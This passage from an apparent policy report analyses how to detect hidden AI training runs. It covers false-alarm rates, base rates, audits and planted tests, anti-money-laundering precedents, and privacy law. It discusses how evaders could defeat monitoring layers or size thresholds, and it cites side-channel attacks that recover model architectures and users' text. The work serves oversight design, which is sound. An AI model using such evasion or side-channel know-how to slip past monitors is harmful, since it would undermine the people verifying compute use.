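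A million accelerators produce 2.88 billion 30-second windows a day. Suppose all the accelerators are doing permitted work other than training. At Rahman and Tajdari's false-alarm rate of 3.06%, the classifier would wrongly flag about 88 million windows a day. If each flag took 20 minutes to check, checking them all would take 3.7 million people working eight-hour days. If 1,000 of the accelerators were secretly training a model, they would add about 2.8 million true flags, or 3% of the total.

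The facility-level test by Kimpson and colleagues has a much lower false-alarm rate, 0.1% by design, and within a day it caught 87% of the best-disguised runs. Suppose a verifier restarts the test every day, and one facility-day in 10,000 contains hidden training. Then

*P* = (0.87 × 0.0001) / (0.87 × 0.0001 + 0.001 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.08

About 8% of alarms would be true, but this figure is uncertain. The simulation results are consistent with false-alarm rates from 0.05%, at which 15% of alarms would be true, to 0.44%, at which 2% would be.

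The daily restart creates many of those false alarms. Without it, each site would have at most a 0.1% chance of ever causing one, provided its windows were independent. But detection would be slower, because the test's running total of evidence shrinks during permitted work, typically by a factor of about 10^24 in a day. A hidden run that could trigger the alarm in 25 minutes if it began just after a restart would need more than three hours if it began after a day of permitted work without a restart, and about three and a half days if it began after a month.

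Kimpson's current probe raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours on one chip. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 270,000 false alarms a day, but one alarm is too few to estimate the rate well. The usual 95% interval around one event runs from 0.025 to 5.6 events, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 7,000 to 1.5 million a day. The monitored chip was also idle for most of that time, so the rate for busy chips could fall outside this range.

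### Deciding when an alarm is worth checking

An alarm that is true 8% of the time is still informative, since it makes hidden training 800 times as likely as it was before. Checking it is worthwhile if

*P* × *H* > *C*

where *H* is the harm that a successful investigation would prevent and *C* is the cost of investigating. At 8%, the harm has to be more than 12.5 times the cost. A treaty inspector might easily accept that, but a cloud provider that risks offending a customer with each inquiry might not.

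Alarms don't all need the same response. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every signal is expensive when intruders are rare, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. It proposes "waiting-time policies" as a compromise.

The data needed to set a threshold limits how high it can practically be raised. To get ten false alarms a day from a million accelerators, a verifier would need a threshold that only one in 288 million permitted windows exceeds. Finding it would require recording hundreds of millions of permitted windows, whereas Kimpson set a threshold with 340.

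### Requiring repeated flags

A verifier could instead wait for several flags in a row. If each permitted window had an independent 3.06% chance of a false flag, the probability of ten in a row would be about 7 × 10^−16. A million accelerators would then produce less than one false alarm in 1,000 years.

But errors in neighboring windows aren't independent, because the windows usually come from the same program on the same chip. A 3.06% false-alarm rate could mean that the classifier mislabels about 3% of the windows from every permitted program, or that it mislabels every window from 3% of the programs and none from the rest. Waiting for ten flags would nearly eliminate false alarms in the first case. In the second, if each accelerator ran one program, about 30,600 of the million accelerators would stay in alarm no matter how many flags the verifier required.

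Kimpson's results show that errors can be far from independent. The monitor flagged about 0.1% of idle windows and raised an alarm when three windows in five were flagged. If the errors were independent, this rule should produce a false alarm about once every three years, but one occurred within 8.35 hours. One reason is that neighboring windows shared four-fifths of their data. Kimpson also tried rules from two flags in three windows to five in five. All of them caught the 188 hidden bursts, and none caused more than four false alarms on the idle chip.

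Statisticians estimate how much repeated measurements are worth with

*n*ₑ = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

where *n* is the number of windows, *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors, and *n*ₑ is the equivalent number of independent windows. If *ρ* were 0.1, the 120 windows in an hour would be worth about nine independent ones. If the same correlation persisted, a month of windows would still be worth fewer than ten.

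Similar sites also tend to have the same false alarms. Companies run the same programs on the same kinds of chips in many buildings, so one software update could give permitted work a training-like rhythm in all of them. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of AI computing at the end of 2025, so a change at one company could affect a large part of the world's supply. If 1,000 sites each have a 0.1% chance of a false alarm on any day, they average one a day in total. If all the false alarms had a shared cause, investigators might get none for almost three years and then 1,000 at once.

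### Combining signals that fail for different reasons

Bayes' rule is easier to apply to several signals when it is written in odds:

odds after the alarm = odds before × *d*/*f*

For the facility test, *d*/*f* is 0.87/0.001, or 870. That turns odds of 1 to 9,999 into about 1 to 11.5, which is the 8% probability found above. Suppose the verifier adds a second signal that detects 90% of hidden runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%, and investigates only if both signals raise an alarm. If their errors are independent, the odds rise by another factor of 90.

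If the second signal instead repeats half of the first one's false alarms, its *d*/*f* falls to 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, and it adds little:

| Setup | Chance that an alarm is true | Hidden runs detected |
|---|---|---|
| Facility test alone | 8% | 87% |
| Second signal with independent errors | 89% | 78% |
| Second signal that repeats half of the false alarms | 14% | 78% |
| Facility test alone, with hidden training in 1 facility-day in 100 | 90% | 87% |

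A power meter and a chip's own counters both respond to the chip's activity, so a permitted job with a training-like cycle could cause false alarms in both. Purchase records or a whistleblower's report are more likely to be wrong for unrelated reasons, so they are better evidence to combine with power readings.

Rahman and Tajdari argue that an evader facing several layers of monitoring would have to defeat all of them at once. This is true only if an alarm from any one layer is enough to start an investigation. Under that rule, the false alarms from all the layers add up. Requiring every layer to raise an alarm reduces false alarms, but then an evader needs to defeat only one layer. A compromise is to investigate when the combined signals make the odds of unauthorized use high enough, whether from one very strong signal or several weaker ones.

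### Watching fewer sites

A small cluster can't finish a very large training run in a useful time, so monitoring it for such runs adds false alarms and few true ones. If every hidden run took place at the largest 1% of sites, watching only those sites would raise the base rate in the example from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. As the table shows, 90% of alarms would then be true.

The improvement depends on hidden runs being more common at large sites. If they were equally common at sites of all sizes, dropping the small sites would reduce false alarms without making the remaining alarms more likely to be true. Evaders could also get around a size cutoff by moving to smaller clusters.

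A fixed computing-power limit for monitoring would soon cover many more sites. The largest data center Epoch AI had recorded was equivalent to 100,000 H100s in September 2024 and 300,000 by June 2025, and the record has doubled about every seven months since August 2024. A verifier that had set its limit to cover only the largest sites in 2024 would have to keep raising it or monitor a growing number of sites.

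### Comparing alarms with declared work

Another problem, which a better classifier cannot solve, is that much training is permitted. Suppose 200,000 of the million accelerators are training models with approval. A classifier with Rahman and Tajdari's detection rate would raise about 640 million flags a day that don't indicate unauthorized use: about 570 million that correctly identify windows of approved training, and about 70 million false flags from the other chips.

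Matching the flags against a list of approved jobs would remove the 570 million. It would leave the flags from chips that operators had declared to be idle or serving a chatbot, where training would be a real discrepancy. The operator usually writes the list, so the verifier still needs a way to check it.

Kimpson draws on earlier work in network security, which found that unusual behavior is hard to detect when permitted behavior is open-ended. An agreement can avoid this problem by requiring operators to declare every workload, so that any undeclared workload counts as a discrepancy. More alarms would then be correct, but many would be for harmless omissions, such as a maintenance program an operator forgot to list.

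### More chips for the same investigators

Legitimate AI computing is growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 companies had sold AI chips with the computing power of about 20 million H100s, of which the equivalent of 12 to 16 million were probably in operation. The total had tripled in a year. Epoch AI's *AI chips* gives a more recent figure for growth in computing capacity of 2.6 times over a year.

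The number of false alarms from a chip-level detector depends on the number of chips, which grows more slowly than total computing power because each new chip does more work. The estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* add up to about 11.6 million chips sold by the end of 2024 and 20.7 million by late 2025, an increase of nearly 80%. These estimates are rough, with the top of a typical 90% interval about twice the bottom. If all 20.7 million chips were doing permitted work other than training, a 3.06% false-alarm rate would mean about 1.8 billion flagged windows a day.

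If the number of chips kept growing by 80% a year, it would rise almost sixfold in three years. The same number of investigators could keep up only if the false-alarm rate fell to about a sixth of its present level. Governments might hire more investigators, but their budgets don't automatically grow with chip sales.

Each alarm can also become less likely to be true as the number of monitored sites grows. In the facility example, if the number of sites tripled while the number of hidden runs stayed the same, the share of true alarms would fall from 8% to 3%. Facility meters have the advantage that their false alarms increase with the number of buildings, not the number of chips inside them.

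### Why nobody knows the base rate

The figure of one facility-day in 10,000 is an assumption. We can't estimate the real rate from published cases because they leave out unauthorized workloads that nobody noticed. Nobody appears to have published an inspection of a random sample of AI workloads either.

In principle, a verifier could calculate the base rate from the share of facility-days that trigger an alarm, *a*:

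*π* = (*a* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*)

The method fails if the uncertainty in the false-alarm rate *f* is larger than *π*. Suppose alarms occurred on 0.15% of facility-days. If *f* were 0.05%, about one facility-day in 870 would contain hidden training. At 0.15%, none would, and at 0.44%, the formula would give a negative number. The simulated results are consistent with all three false-alarm rates, so an observer could not tell from the alarms whether there was no hidden training or more than ten times the assumed amount.

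The base rate also depends on what the verifier counts. One run using 1,000 of 20 million chips for 90 days occupies about one chip-day in 81,000 over a year. If the run is at one of 1,000 monitored sites, it occupies about one facility-day in 4,000. A base rate for one kind of detector therefore has to be converted before it can be used for another.

The rate of unauthorized use is not constant. Effective monitoring should deter some evaders, so a larger share of the remaining alarms would be false. For AI systems that act without permission, the rate could change with each new model, so even a good measurement might soon be out of date.

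### Audits and planted tests

Random audits could provide better evidence. Inspectors would choose some sites and times by lottery, whether or not there had been an alarm, and establish what the chips were doing. If they investigated only alarms, they would learn how many were false but nothing about the unauthorized runs the detector missed.

Audits need large samples when the target is rare. By a standard rule of thumb, if inspectors check *n* random cases and find no violations, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/*n*. If they check 300 random facility-days and find no hidden training, they can be 95% confident that it occurs on fewer than 1% of facility-days. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence would take 30,000 facility-days with no violations.

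The same rule applies to false alarms. To show that a facility test has a false-alarm rate below 0.1%, a verifier would need to observe about 3,000 facility-days of work known to be permitted and see no alarms. One hundred sites could supply that in a month, but if they all ran the same software, the evidence would be worth much less than 3,000 independent days.

Planted tests measure the detection rate. The verifier arranges a training run without telling the people who watch the monitor, then sees whether they find it. The number of tests required is about

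*n* = 1.96² × *d*(1 − *d*) / *m*²

where *m* is the acceptable margin of error. If the detection rate is near 87%, measuring it to within five percentage points takes about 174 independent tests, and each kind of disguise needs its own set. Even a perfect score leaves some doubt. Kimpson's 188 detections out of 188 are compatible with missing up to 1.6% of similar bursts.

At $3 per accelerator-hour, a planted run using 10,000 accelerators for a day would cost $720,000, so 174 such tests would cost about $125 million. It would be cheaper to test the analysts on training that an operator has already declared, without showing them the declaration. But such training is usually undisguised, so the verifier would still have to pay for some disguised tests.

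Occasional planted runs would also show whether investigators who have seen hundreds of false alarms dismiss new ones without looking closely. A random audit might also find a disguise that none of the planted runs used, provided the inspectors can examine the job itself instead of relying on the signals it was designed to imitate.

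## Reporting suspicious compute use: lessons from anti-money-laundering

Banks have dealt with rare offenses and frequent false alarms for decades. US law requires them to watch for money laundering (disguising the proceeds of crime as honest income) and to report suspicions to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). Other countries have similar rules, based on standards from the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body. Heim and colleagues cite these requirements as a precedent for cloud providers, which could also keep records, check customers and refuse service to those who break the rules.

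### From an alert to an investigation

*Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, describes how 11 banks check new customers. When someone opens an account, the bank records the person's name, address, date of birth and tax number. For a company, it also identifies the owners. It then asks what the account is for and assigns a risk rating, which determines how closely it will watch the account. These checks cost the 11 banks an average of about $15 per new account.

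Software or staff then look for unusual transactions and raise alerts. A reviewer dismisses most alerts and investigates the rest. If the bank still suspects a crime and at least $5,000 is involved, it generally has to file a suspicious activity report, without telling the customer. The bank also files a currency transaction report whenever a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day, whether or not anything looks wrong.

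A cloud provider could follow much the same steps:

| Step | Bank | Cloud provider |
|---|---|---|
| Customer check | Identity, owners and purpose of the account | Identity, owners and declared workload |
| Automatic report | More than $10,000 in cash in a day | More than a set number of accelerator-hours for one owner |
| Alert | Payments that don't fit the customer | Telemetry or power draw that doesn't fit the declared workload |
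| Human review | Compare the payments with the customer's business | Compare the alert with bills, job logs and the customer's explanation |
| Confidential report | To FinCEN | To a regulator, such as the Commerce Department under the 2024 draft rule |
| Investigation | Police or tax investigators obtain financial records | Inspectors obtain training records |

Information also flows from investigators to banks. According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), investigators asked banks about 6,883 suspects through the agency that year and received 64,259 matches, more than nine per suspect. After one compute provider reported a customer, a regulator could similarly ask the others whether they served the same owner.

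Banks are also allowed to share information directly with each other, but only about 65,000 of that year's 4.8 million suspicious activity reports mentioned such sharing. This is some reason to make a central body responsible for linking accounts, rather than relying on providers to contact each other.

### The 90–95% figure

Articles about bank monitoring often give a false-positive rate of 90–95%. In *End the False Positive Alerts Plague in Anti-Money Laundering (AML) Systems*, Furst credits the figure to a report by the accounting firm PwC. In an outline of the standard process, PwC (2019) calls an alert a "false positive" if a reviewer considers it not suspicious and drops it. By that definition, the figure is the share of alerts that reviewers dismissed, some of which may have involved real crimes that they missed.

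The 95% figure is also not a detector's false-alarm rate, which is the share of honest payments that it flags. Suppose a bank processes a million honest payments, and its software raises 1,000 alerts, of which 950 are false. Then 95% of the alerts are false, but the false-alarm rate is under 0.1%. Some companies also apply the figure to other systems, as the software vendor Sayari does with programs that match customers' names.

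Survey evidence is more varied. ACAMS's *Global AML Insight Series* (2010) asked compliance officers at large financial institutions what share of their alerts deserved investigation. The roughly 50 answers averaged 24%, but more than half were 10% or less. The 90–95% range is therefore plausible for many banks, but not as an average for all of them.

Even fewer alerts lead to a report. One community bank in GAO's study reviewed about 7,000 alerts in 2018, investigated 60 and filed nine reports. In the Bank Policy Institute's industry survey, *Getting to Effectiveness*, banks reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or one for every 25 alerts.

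### What the reports achieve

Most reports receive little attention. Among banks that kept track in the Bank Policy Institute survey, the median bank heard back from law enforcement on 4% of its suspicious activity reports. Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated in 2017 that authorities investigated about 10% of such reports further. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) found that investigators using FinCEN's portal had opened only 5.4% of the cash reports filed from 2014 through 2023.

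These figures understate the reports' value, because investigators may read a report without contacting the bank, and an old report can become useful when its subject comes under suspicion. At the criminal investigation branch of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), 11.7% of the investigations opened in fiscal year 2025 began with a bank report of some kind, but 88.6% had at least one report about the main suspect. The reports seem more useful for building cases than for starting them.

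That would be disappointing for compute monitoring, whose main purpose is to find runs nobody suspected. But past reports could still help inspectors reconstruct a developer's history after a whistleblower came forward.

The banks in the 2017 survey spent about $2.4 billion and employed over 14,000 people on compliance, including sanctions checks. A later survey by the same group, cited in Consumer Finance Monitor's *Second in a Two-Part Series on the Utility of BSA Filings*, found that a suspicious activity report took 21.41 hours on average, about ten times FinCEN's estimate. The burden is heavier for small banks. GAO put compliance costs at about 2% of operating expenses for the three smallest banks it studied and under 1% for the three largest.

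The clearest figures on recovered money come from a FinCEN program for victims of online fraud. In fiscal year 2025, victims and their banks reported $362.6 million in losses to the program. FinCEN's partners froze half of that and returned $95.5 million, about a quarter. These cases start with a victim who knows a crime has occurred, so they resemble the theft of an API key more than a hidden training run.

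Nobody can calculate the return on the anti-money-laundering system as a whole. GAO (2024) found that the U.S. government does not collect comprehensive data on financial crime across agencies, which makes it hard to know whether its efforts work.

### Defensive reporting and closed accounts

A bank's incentives favor filing. Let *q* be the chance that an unreported transaction later brings a penalty, *F* the size of the penalty and *c* the cost of filing. A bank that wants to minimize its costs files whenever

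*q* × *F* > *c*

GAO found that completing and filing the forms accounted for only about 7% of what banks spend on suspicious activity reporting, so a report that turns out to be useless costs the bank little extra. If filing costs $100 after the review is done, and a missed case could bring a $1 million penalty, the bank can expect to save money by filing whenever the chance of a penalty is above 1 in 10,000.

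Greg Baer, testifying for the banking industry (*Testimony of Greg Baer*, 2017), called these filings "defensive" because they protect a bank if a customer later proves to be a criminal. He complained that examiners judge banks by the number of alerts and reports because they do not see which reports helped solve a crime. The industry had an interest in lighter rules, but banks did risk punishment. Federal agencies cited about 23% of the banks they supervised for violations each year from 2015 to 2018, though few of the violations involved weaknesses in a bank's overall program. FinCEN's penalties for all types of institution exceeded $1.3 billion in fiscal year 2025.

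In the peer-reviewed paper *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), the economist Előd Takáts models how banks respond to fines for failing to report money laundering. In the model, larger fines lead banks to report weaker suspicions, and investigators can no longer tell which reports matter. If banks reported every transaction, investigators would learn no more than if banks reported none. The same could happen if a regulator fined cloud providers for every training run they missed. A provider with millions of telemetry flags could forward them all and claim to have complied.

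Banks can also avoid penalties by refusing customers. GAO found that banks in its study limited higher-risk products and services to control compliance costs. Little data exists on how many legitimate customers lose their accounts, but the special reports that banks file on cannabis businesses give a partial figure. According to The Marijuana Herald's *FinCEN Releases Latest Cannabis Banking Data, Raising Questions Over Reporting Rules* (2025), about 13% of these reports recorded that a bank had ended its relationship with the customer, while about 80% flagged nothing suspicious. A business can have several reports, so these percentages don't measure the share of businesses affected.

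Losing a cloud account could be worse than losing a bank account. The United States has thousands of banks, but perhaps fewer than ten companies can host a leading training run, and a developer dropped by one might not find another with enough free accelerators.

### The law against splitting payments

An automatic reporting threshold gives people a reason to stay just below it. US law therefore makes it a crime to split cash transactions to avoid a report, a practice called structuring. In 1987 the Treasury also began requiring banks to add up related transactions made in the same day, much as Seferis and Fist would add up related computing jobs.

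Structuring can be a crime even if the money is honestly earned, and honest people can produce the same pattern by accident. A shopkeeper whose insurance covers only $10,000 in cash has a good reason to make frequent deposits just below that amount. The IRS could seize such an account in a civil case without convicting the owner of a crime. In 2017 the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reported that roughly nine in ten structuring cases in its sample involved money from legal sources. Congress responded in 2019 by limiting these seizures to money that came from a crime or that the owner had split up to conceal a crime other than structuring.

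Developers also have innocent reasons to split their computing between two providers. One may be cheaper, or neither may have enough free accelerators for the whole job. A law against compute structuring should therefore require proof that the developer intended to evade a rule and that the combined run would have been subject to it. Otherwise it could punish a startup that split its work to save money or get enough capacity.

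The threshold also needs regular adjustment. The $10,000 cash-reporting threshold dates from 1972 and would have been about $72,880 in 2023 had it kept up with inflation. GAO calculated that an adjusted threshold would have eliminated at least 90% of cash reports in every year since 2014. Computing thresholds are harder to adjust because cheaper hardware is a reason to raise them, while better algorithms are a reason to lower them.

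### Reforms in 2025 and 2026

The US government now accepts much of the banks' criticism. In April, FinCEN (2026) proposed letting banks shift effort from low-risk to high-risk customers. Under the proposal, once a bank had properly established its program, regulators could take certain actions only over the most serious failures. The Federal Reserve issued a matching proposal in July, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). As of September, FinCEN had not issued a final rule.

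K2 Integrity, a consulting firm, points out that the proposal does not change the suspicious activity and cash reports or require investigators to disclose more about how they use the reports. The proposal might reduce defensive reporting by making penalties less likely, but banks would still not learn which reports were worth filing.

Another change makes customers harder to identify. In August 2026 FinCEN permanently exempted US companies from reporting their true owners to the government. Sanneh (2026) explains in *Beneficial ownership regime's demise removes tool for banks* that banks had hoped to use the database of these reports for their own checks. Cloud providers trying to link accounts held by related US companies will not have it either.

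The EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority will directly supervise major institutions and examine how well they handle alerts, according to Sayari (2026). A central supervisor for cloud providers could similarly apply one standard across countries, which would make it harder for developers to seek out the most lenient one.

### How far the comparison holds

Large-scale computing should be easier to monitor than payments because it involves far fewer customers. Suppose providers automatically reported any owner who used 20.5 million H100-hours in a year, about a quarter of a 10^26-operation run. Epoch AI's upper estimate of 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025 would supply about 140 billion H100-hours a year, so at most about 6,800 owners could reach the threshold. If each report took 21.41 hours, as at a bank, the work would occupy about 75 people. The actual number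 of owners reported would be much lower because a few companies use so much of the computing, though the maximum will rise as companies install more chips.

Compute providers would also have more time than banks to review suspicious activity. Stolen money can leave an account within minutes, but a large training run lasts for weeks, so a provider could question the customer before the run finished.

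Banks have an easier task than cloud providers in some ways. The law defines the crimes banks look for, whereas whether a training run is authorized can depend on a permit or contract that the provider has never seen. Banks can also use tax numbers to recognize the same customer at different institutions, while cloud providers have no common identifier. Many of the largest users of AI computing also own their data centers, so they would have to report on themselves.

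Banks can also learn from confirmed crimes. In fiscal year 2025, FinCEN issued a dozen alerts, notices and analyses describing how criminals move money, and investigators nominated 37 successful prosecutions for its annual awards. People who monitor compute have almost no confirmed cases of hidden training to learn from, so they must rely mainly on disguises that researchers invented.

Even with real cases, banks get little feedback. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) found that law enforcement agencies usually do not track whether reports were useful, so FinCEN cannot tell the banks. Bloomberg Law's *Making SARs More Effective* describes how banks, as a result, judge a report by whether it is clear and complete instead of whether it helped an investigation.

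### Design choices for compute reporting

The banks' experience supports separating automatic reports from reports of suspicion. An automatic report would depend only on accelerator-hours per owner, so a provider would not have to guess what a regulator might later find suspicious. A report of suspicion would require a person to explain why the workload did not match its declaration. Raw classifier flags should not count as reports, because they would overwhelm the regulator.

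The regulator should review the threshold every year and publish how many reports investigators opened. In 2024, more than 50 years after the cash-reporting threshold took effect, GAO recommended that FinCEN reduce the number of unused cash reports. A compute rule could avoid that delay by ending any type of report that investigators rarely used, unless the regulator gave a reason to keep it.

With a few thousand reports a year, a regulator could also tell the provider whether each one ended in an innocent explanation, a confirmed violation or no answer. Providers could use the confirmed cases to improve their classifiers. American Bankers Association proposals would let banks flag their most important reports, and cloud providers could do the same. Inspectors should also audit a random sample of dismissed alerts, because feedback on reports would not cover them.

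US law protects banks from customers' lawsuits over suspicious activity reports, and cloud providers would need similar protection for reports made in good faith. To discourage providers from filing needless reports to protect themselves, the law should also protect a provider that investigates an alert properly, records its reasons and wrongly decides not to report. It should reserve heavy penalties for providers that ignore alerts or conceal their own training. Employees who report such concealment also need protection, since a provider that trains its own models is unlikely to report itself.

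Customers need protection from mistaken reports. A report alone should not justify closing an account, and the provider should normally ask the customer for an explanation before filing one. Banks have to be careful about asking because a criminal who learns of a report can move the money. A developer halfway through a run on tens of thousands of accelerators cannot move the run as easily, although one who expected an inspection could copy the weights or destroy records. The rule could therefore let providers file without asking when they have evidence of deliberate concealment.

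## Limiting the cost to privacy, trade secrets and civil liberties

Any system that reports suspicious computing will also collect information about customers who have done nothing wrong. This can cause three kinds of harm, each affecting different people.

Monitoring can expose people's data, such as the questions they ask a chatbot or the medical records a hospital uses to train a model. These people usually have no contract with the data center and may never learn that anyone looked at their data.

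Monitoring AI workloads can reveal a developer's methods or plans and so harm the developer and its investors. The risk is greater on rented hardware because several large cloud providers develop models that compete with their customers' models.

The broadest harm is that governments could gain a general power to watch computing. This power could hurt researchers, journalists or small companies that a government dislikes, even if the readings never revealed any text.

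### What power and utilization readings reveal

Rahman and Tajdari call their nine counters, sampled once a second, "content-agnostic" and "privacy-preserving" because the monitor never reads weights, training data or training settings. Those labels are accurate for what the monitor collects, but someone might still infer private information from the readings.

By a rough estimate, the counters supply too little information to reveal what users of a busy chatbot are typing. If each counter can take about 1,000 values, it supplies at most 10 bits a second, or 90 bits for all nine. Ordinary text carries roughly 3 bits per token even after very good compression, so a GPU handling 1,000 tokens a second processes about 3,000 bits of text each second. A private model writing 20 tokens a second produces only about 60 bits, so this limit alone doesn't rule out recovering its text, although most changes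 in temperature and clock speed have nothing to do with the wording.

The readings can still reveal what kind of work a company does, on how many chips and for how long. An observer who has recordings of a particular program may also be able to identify it from the readings, as Copos and Peisert showed with their rack sensor.

Sensors closer to the chip can reveal more. In *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (2022), Maia and colleagues put a magnetic sensor costing about $3 on a GPU's power cable. They could infer the type, size and order of a model's layers from the signal of a single query. This works because a model runs its layers in sequence and each kind of layer produces a recognizable signal. The researchers needed physical access to the cable, the dimensions of the input, and a classifier trained on the signals of known layers.

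Gargiulo and Kulp clamped their probe around the same kind of cable, so a verifier's sensor might expose the same trade secret. They also cite later attacks that used physical signals to recover architectures and weights, including one that worked at long range.

Some of a model's internal signals reveal nearly all of the text it processes. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, trained a decoder to reconstruct text from the chosen experts. It recovered 91.2% of tokens in 32-token passages, while a simpler decoder recovered 63.1%. Adding noise to the selections reduced the leak but did not stop it.

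The choice of experts reveals so much because the model makes a new choice in every layer. Choosing 4 of 32 experts allows 35,960 combinations, which can carry about 15 bits. Over 24 layers, that is up to 363 bits for one token, four times what the nine counters could supply in a second.

An eavesdropper would need the list of experts chosen for each token to recover users' text. Nuriyev and Kulp suggest that a company running part of a model in a distributed system might see this list, or that an attacker might obtain it through a physical side channel. They trained their decoder on 100 million tokens of example text, so an eavesdropper would probably also need to run the same model. Their result is a good reason to keep expert selections out of a monitoring system, but it is not evidence that once-a-second counters reveal users' text.

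Network records can reveal the content of encrypted messages. In *What Was Your Prompt?* (2024), Weiss and colleagues intercepted encrypted replies from AI assistants and accurately reconstructed 29% of the replies from the sizes of the packets. Providers can prevent this by padding packets or sending several tokens together. A monitor that needs only the daily volume of traffic between two sites should not record individual packets.

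### What a competitor could learn from totals

Even coarse readings can reveal a company's plans. Suppose a competitor learns that a developer trained on 60,000 H100s for 90 days, or about 1.6 × 10^26 operations at 34% utilization. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so if the competitor guesses that the developer used 20 tokens per weight, a common rule of thumb,

1.6 × 10^26 = 6 × *W* × 20*W*

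where *W* is the number of weights. The answer is about 1.2 trillion. This could be far off, since many developers use more text per weight, and a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its weights for each token. But the date on which training stopped would still suggest when the next product might launch.

This information loses much of its value once the product is public, so a regulator could wait until after the launch to share detailed figures with other agencies. The regulator itself would need them earlier to check a run in progress.

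### US rulings on heat, electricity and location

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bars unreasonable government searches, and police usually need a warrant to search a home. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), federal agents who suspected Danny Kyllo of growing cannabis under hot lamps had pointed a thermal imager at his house. The government argued that the imager detected only heat leaving the outside of the building. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that using the imager was a search and required a warrant, because the public did not generally use such devices and it had revealed details of the inside of a home. That reasoning weakens any claim that a signal is harmless just because it is physical.

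*Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018) concerned a city-owned utility in Illinois that recorded homes' electricity use every 15 minutes and kept the data for up to three years. A federal appeals court held that this was a search, since the readings could show when people were home and what they were doing. But it found the search reasonable without a warrant, because the city was modernizing the grid rather than looking for crimes. The court warned that it might decide differently if the utility took readings more often or gave police easier access.

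In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that investigators generally needed a warrant to get a suspect's location records from phone companies. They had obtained 127 days of records without one. Earlier rulings had let the government collect bank and telephone records without a warrant, reasoning that customers had already shared them with a company. The Court treated location records differently because they were so detailed and people could hardly avoid creating them, but it left the older rule in place for ordinary business records. A cloud invoice is probably closer to a bank record, while years of detailed readings tied to one person might receive more protection.

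Courts still disagree about how to treat bulk records. Nishar and Crocker (2026) report in *As Federal Court Rules ALPRs are Mass Surveillance, EFF Gets Disappointing Ruling* that a California court dismissed a challenge to San Jose's warrantless searches of license-plate data, while a federal court called license-plate readers mass surveillance.

### Sacramento's search for cannabis growers

A dispute in Sacramento shows what can happen when police search everyone's electricity records for signs of a forbidden activity. For more than a decade, the Sacramento Municipal Utility District (SMUD), a public utility, helped police look for cannabis growers. When police asked about a zip code, SMUD gave them the names, addresses and electricity use of customers who used more than a certain amount.

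That level fell from 7,000 kWh a month in 2014 to 2,800 in 2023, according to Privacy Guides' *California Court Ends Smart Meter Dragnet Surveillance Program* (2025). SMUD sent police more than 33,000 tips. Its analysts admitted that air conditioning, a heat pump or a large house could explain high use, and one said their own home had used 3,500 kWh the previous month. An analyst also listed a household's Asian ethnicity as a reason for suspicion.

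A similar search would catch people who run AI at home. Five accelerators that each draw 700 W use about 2,500 kWh a month, so ordinary household use could easily push the total over SMUD's 2023 level.

The Asian American Liberation Network and a resident sued SMUD and the city in September 2022, and a second resident later joined them. The digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) represented them. EFF's *AALN v. SMUD Complaint* (2022) alleged that police obtained the data without court orders. SMUD argued, among other things, that its customers had consented. The City of Sacramento (2025) stressed the public dangers of illegal growing in homes.

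The residents won on narrow grounds. Sacramento County Superior Court's *Judgment Granting in Part and Denying in Part Peremptory Writ of Mandate* (January 8, 2026) found that SMUD had violated a state law protecting customers' data. Police had regularly requested data on whole zip codes, using a form that SMUD had written with the words "ongoing investigation" already printed on it. But the court rejected the claim under the California Constitution and every claim against the city, and held that the Asian American Liberation Network had no standing to sue.

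SMUD must stop giving lists based on zip codes to police unless there is an ongoing investigation. The order protects all 650,000 customers in practice, but it rests on a statute, so California's legislature could change the rule.

EFF's *Motion for Attorney's Fees and Costs* (2026) asked for about $2.1 million for more than four years of work. EFF lists a ruling on fees that became final on May 22, 2026, and a "final return of writ" dated May 28. Neither entry names the case, but both appear to belong to it. In a return, SMUD confirms that it has complied, so the order seems to have taken effect. The list shows no appeal.

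### Homes, businesses and contracts

Data centers get less protection than homes. In *Dow Chemical Co. v. United States* (1986), the Supreme Court let environmental regulators photograph a 2,000-acre chemical plant from an aircraft without a warrant. Courts would probably treat a satellite's thermal image of a data center similarly.

Regulators who want to enter a data center usually need consent or a warrant. Under *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), they can get a warrant without evidence of a violation if they show that they chose the site under a neutral inspection plan. *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) held that hotels must have a chance to challenge a demand for guest records before facing a penalty. Cloud providers could make the same argument against a law that required them to open their records on demand.

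The Fourth Amendment does not restrict a private provider that monitors its own customers, so customers depend more on their contracts for privacy. Large customers may be able to negotiate limits on what the provider collects, but small ones usually have to accept the standard terms. US law generally bars public cloud providers from voluntarily giving customer records to the government, with exceptions for consent and emergencies. If a law required providers to monitor their customers, a court might treat the monitoring as a government search.

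Trade secrets have separate protection. Federal officials who leak them can face criminal charges. The government may also owe compensation under *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984) if it breaks a promise of confidentiality, but compensation does not make the information secret again.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation covers information about identifiable people, such as a household's meter readings or an employee's account logs, but generally not a data center's total power draw. Anyone collecting personal data needs a legal basis, may collect only what is necessary, and must delete it when the need ends. The EU's 2016 directive on trade secrets protects companies from theft and leaks but allows laws that require disclosure to authorities.

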